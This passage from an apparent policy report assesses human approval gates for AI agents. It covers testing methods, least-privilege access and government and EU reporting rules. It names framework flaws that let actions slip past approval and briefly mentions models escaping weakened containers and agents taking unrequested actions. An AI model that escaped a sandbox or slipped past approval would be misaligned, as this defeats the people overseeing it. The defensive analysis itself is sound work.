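| Every risky action reaches the gate | A test of each route, plus a test that a permitted action succeeds | PraisonAI's streaming |
| The person sees what will run | A comparison of prompts with a log of what ran, including long commands and linked files | OpenClaw's shortened display, Cursor's links |
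| One answer covers one action | A list of saved approvals, and tests with slightly different actions | OpenClaw's wrappers |
| The gate blocks when something breaks | Tests with nobody answering and with the sandbox service switched off | CrewAI's fallback |
| People refuse harmful requests | The share of planted harmful requests that staff refused | None in the advisories |

A test needs many planted requests to prove much. If staff refuse all 20 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 refusals in a row. A small company can't easily arrange that many, and staff who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

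Test results also go out of date. OpenClaw once introduced an approval flaw in a change meant to harden approvals, so a result from last month's version may not hold for this month's. A company can automate most of these tests and repeat them after every update, but it will probably test its staff less often, for instance when the prompts change or daily requests rise sharply.

Good results would still leave some harmful actions approved, and a flaw could bypass the approval gate. Deployers therefore need protections that don't depend on human approval. Suppose a library uses an agent to send overdue notices. The agent needs to read due dates and send email from one address. If its login also allows changes to members' accounts, one mistaken approval could delete borrowing records. With a narrower login, the worst outcome is a batch of wrong emails. Narrow access also helps when there is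 no attacker. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent.

A framework's own access checks are not enough for this purpose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built for security and one that runs an agent inside a protective wrapper. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code can interfere with the access controls. Operating systems have long kept these jobs separate, and the paper recommends that agents do the same.

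Isolation has drawbacks too. In Rashidi's survey, a system that kept an agent's components apart added less than 30 percent overhead on most of the requests tested. Another study found that capable models could escape from containers with deliberately planted weaknesses. Narrow credentials take time to set up, and the agent will fail at any task its owner didn't anticipate. For an agent that can change live data, these restrictions still seem better than relying on a person to catch every mistake.

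### What governments advise

CISA (2026) released the joint guidance in the United States on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, and agents to stop and ask when a situation is uncertain. They also recommend isolating agents and giving them credentials only when they need them for a privileged action. The guidance fits the failures in the advisories well.

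The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Hermes's default mode, in which a second language model decides which flagged commands reach a person, appears to conflict with this advice. Its developers could reply that the operator chose the mode and that the second model only applies the operator's policy. The guidance does not settle the point, and elsewhere it recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy.

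Most of the agencies' advice on approval is about where to require it. One item recommends regular assessments of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including "human-in-the-loop processes", but the agencies give no method, frequency or passing result. An assessor who looked only for evasion could also miss other failures, such as an agent running the wrong command because the framework shortened the approval prompt.

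NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency on connecting agents to outside tools, identifies a further weakness. After a user approves an MCP server, the operator can often change what the server does or which data it uses without asking the user again. This resembles an overbroad saved approval, except that the problem arises when the server changes after approval.

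The NSA's recommendations only partly address this problem. The agency advises organisations to sandbox tools, log the exact parameters of every call, and tie each message to a time and context so that nobody can reuse it. These measures would limit the damage and help investigators compare what ran with what someone approved. But none of the nine recommendations covers asking for approval again after a server changes, or testing whether approval works. A framework could store a fingerprint of each server's tool descriptions and ask for approval again when the descriptions change. But users would see a new prompt after many harmless updates, and a server could still change its behaviour without changing its descriptions.

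In a notice dated 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended keeping a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. An organisation could follow that advice and still have people approving commands they can't fully see, if its approval prompt shows only half of each command.

### What the EU now requires

Unlike the guidance, the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding law. It covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, including software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that malicious actors are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

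The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA through a single online platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live by 14 September.

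Open-source stewards have a similar duty. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but do not manufacture it. ENISA says they must report to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, a guide for open-source projects, adds that they should notify affected users.

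The starting date for stewards is less clear. *Art. 24 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article on stewards, says the article applies from 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other obligations begin. ENISA's factsheet and TechTarget both include stewards in the reporting duties that started in September 2026. A steward that learns of an attack would be wise to follow the earlier date.

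Few of the flaws in the advisories would have required a report. According to TechTarget, the reporting duty excludes routine bugs and vulnerabilities that developers patch before anyone exploits them. CISA listed no known exploitation of OpenClaw's environment flaw or the two flaws in Semantic Kernel. If a model misunderstands a request and a shortened prompt hides the mistake, no malicious actor has exploited anything. Serious damage might still count as a severe incident, though.

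Langflow is the clearest exception. Attackers exploited its flaw in March, before the duty began. Under the present rules, a manufacturer would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attacks. It would not have had to release the fix any sooner, because the reporting duties set no deadline for fixes. The 14-day limit for the final report starts only once a corrective measure exists, so it doesn't apply if the manufacturer never produces one.

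The reports could still improve the evidence on how long fixes take, because they should record when a manufacturer learned of an attack. ENISA could publish typical intervals between that date and the fix without naming products. These figures would cover only exploited flaws, and may leave out a long period between the first report of a flaw and the discovery of an attack.

The reporting duties therefore don't require a product to have human approval, or require anyone to test whether it works. Stewards will also need a documented cybersecurity policy under Article 24, but a policy can describe an approval gate that fails. Of the official documents, only the joint guidance recommends testing approval, and it doesn't define the test.

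Public bodies could start by asking for the evidence in the table above whenever they buy or approve an agent. No study has measured whether this would prevent harm, and producing the evidence would take time and money. Small open-source projects could not easily provide all of it, and they don't know how each customer has configured the software. The company that deploys the agent can provide it more easily because it chooses the settings and can test its own staff. Developers can help by publishing automated tests that deployers can run on their own installations.
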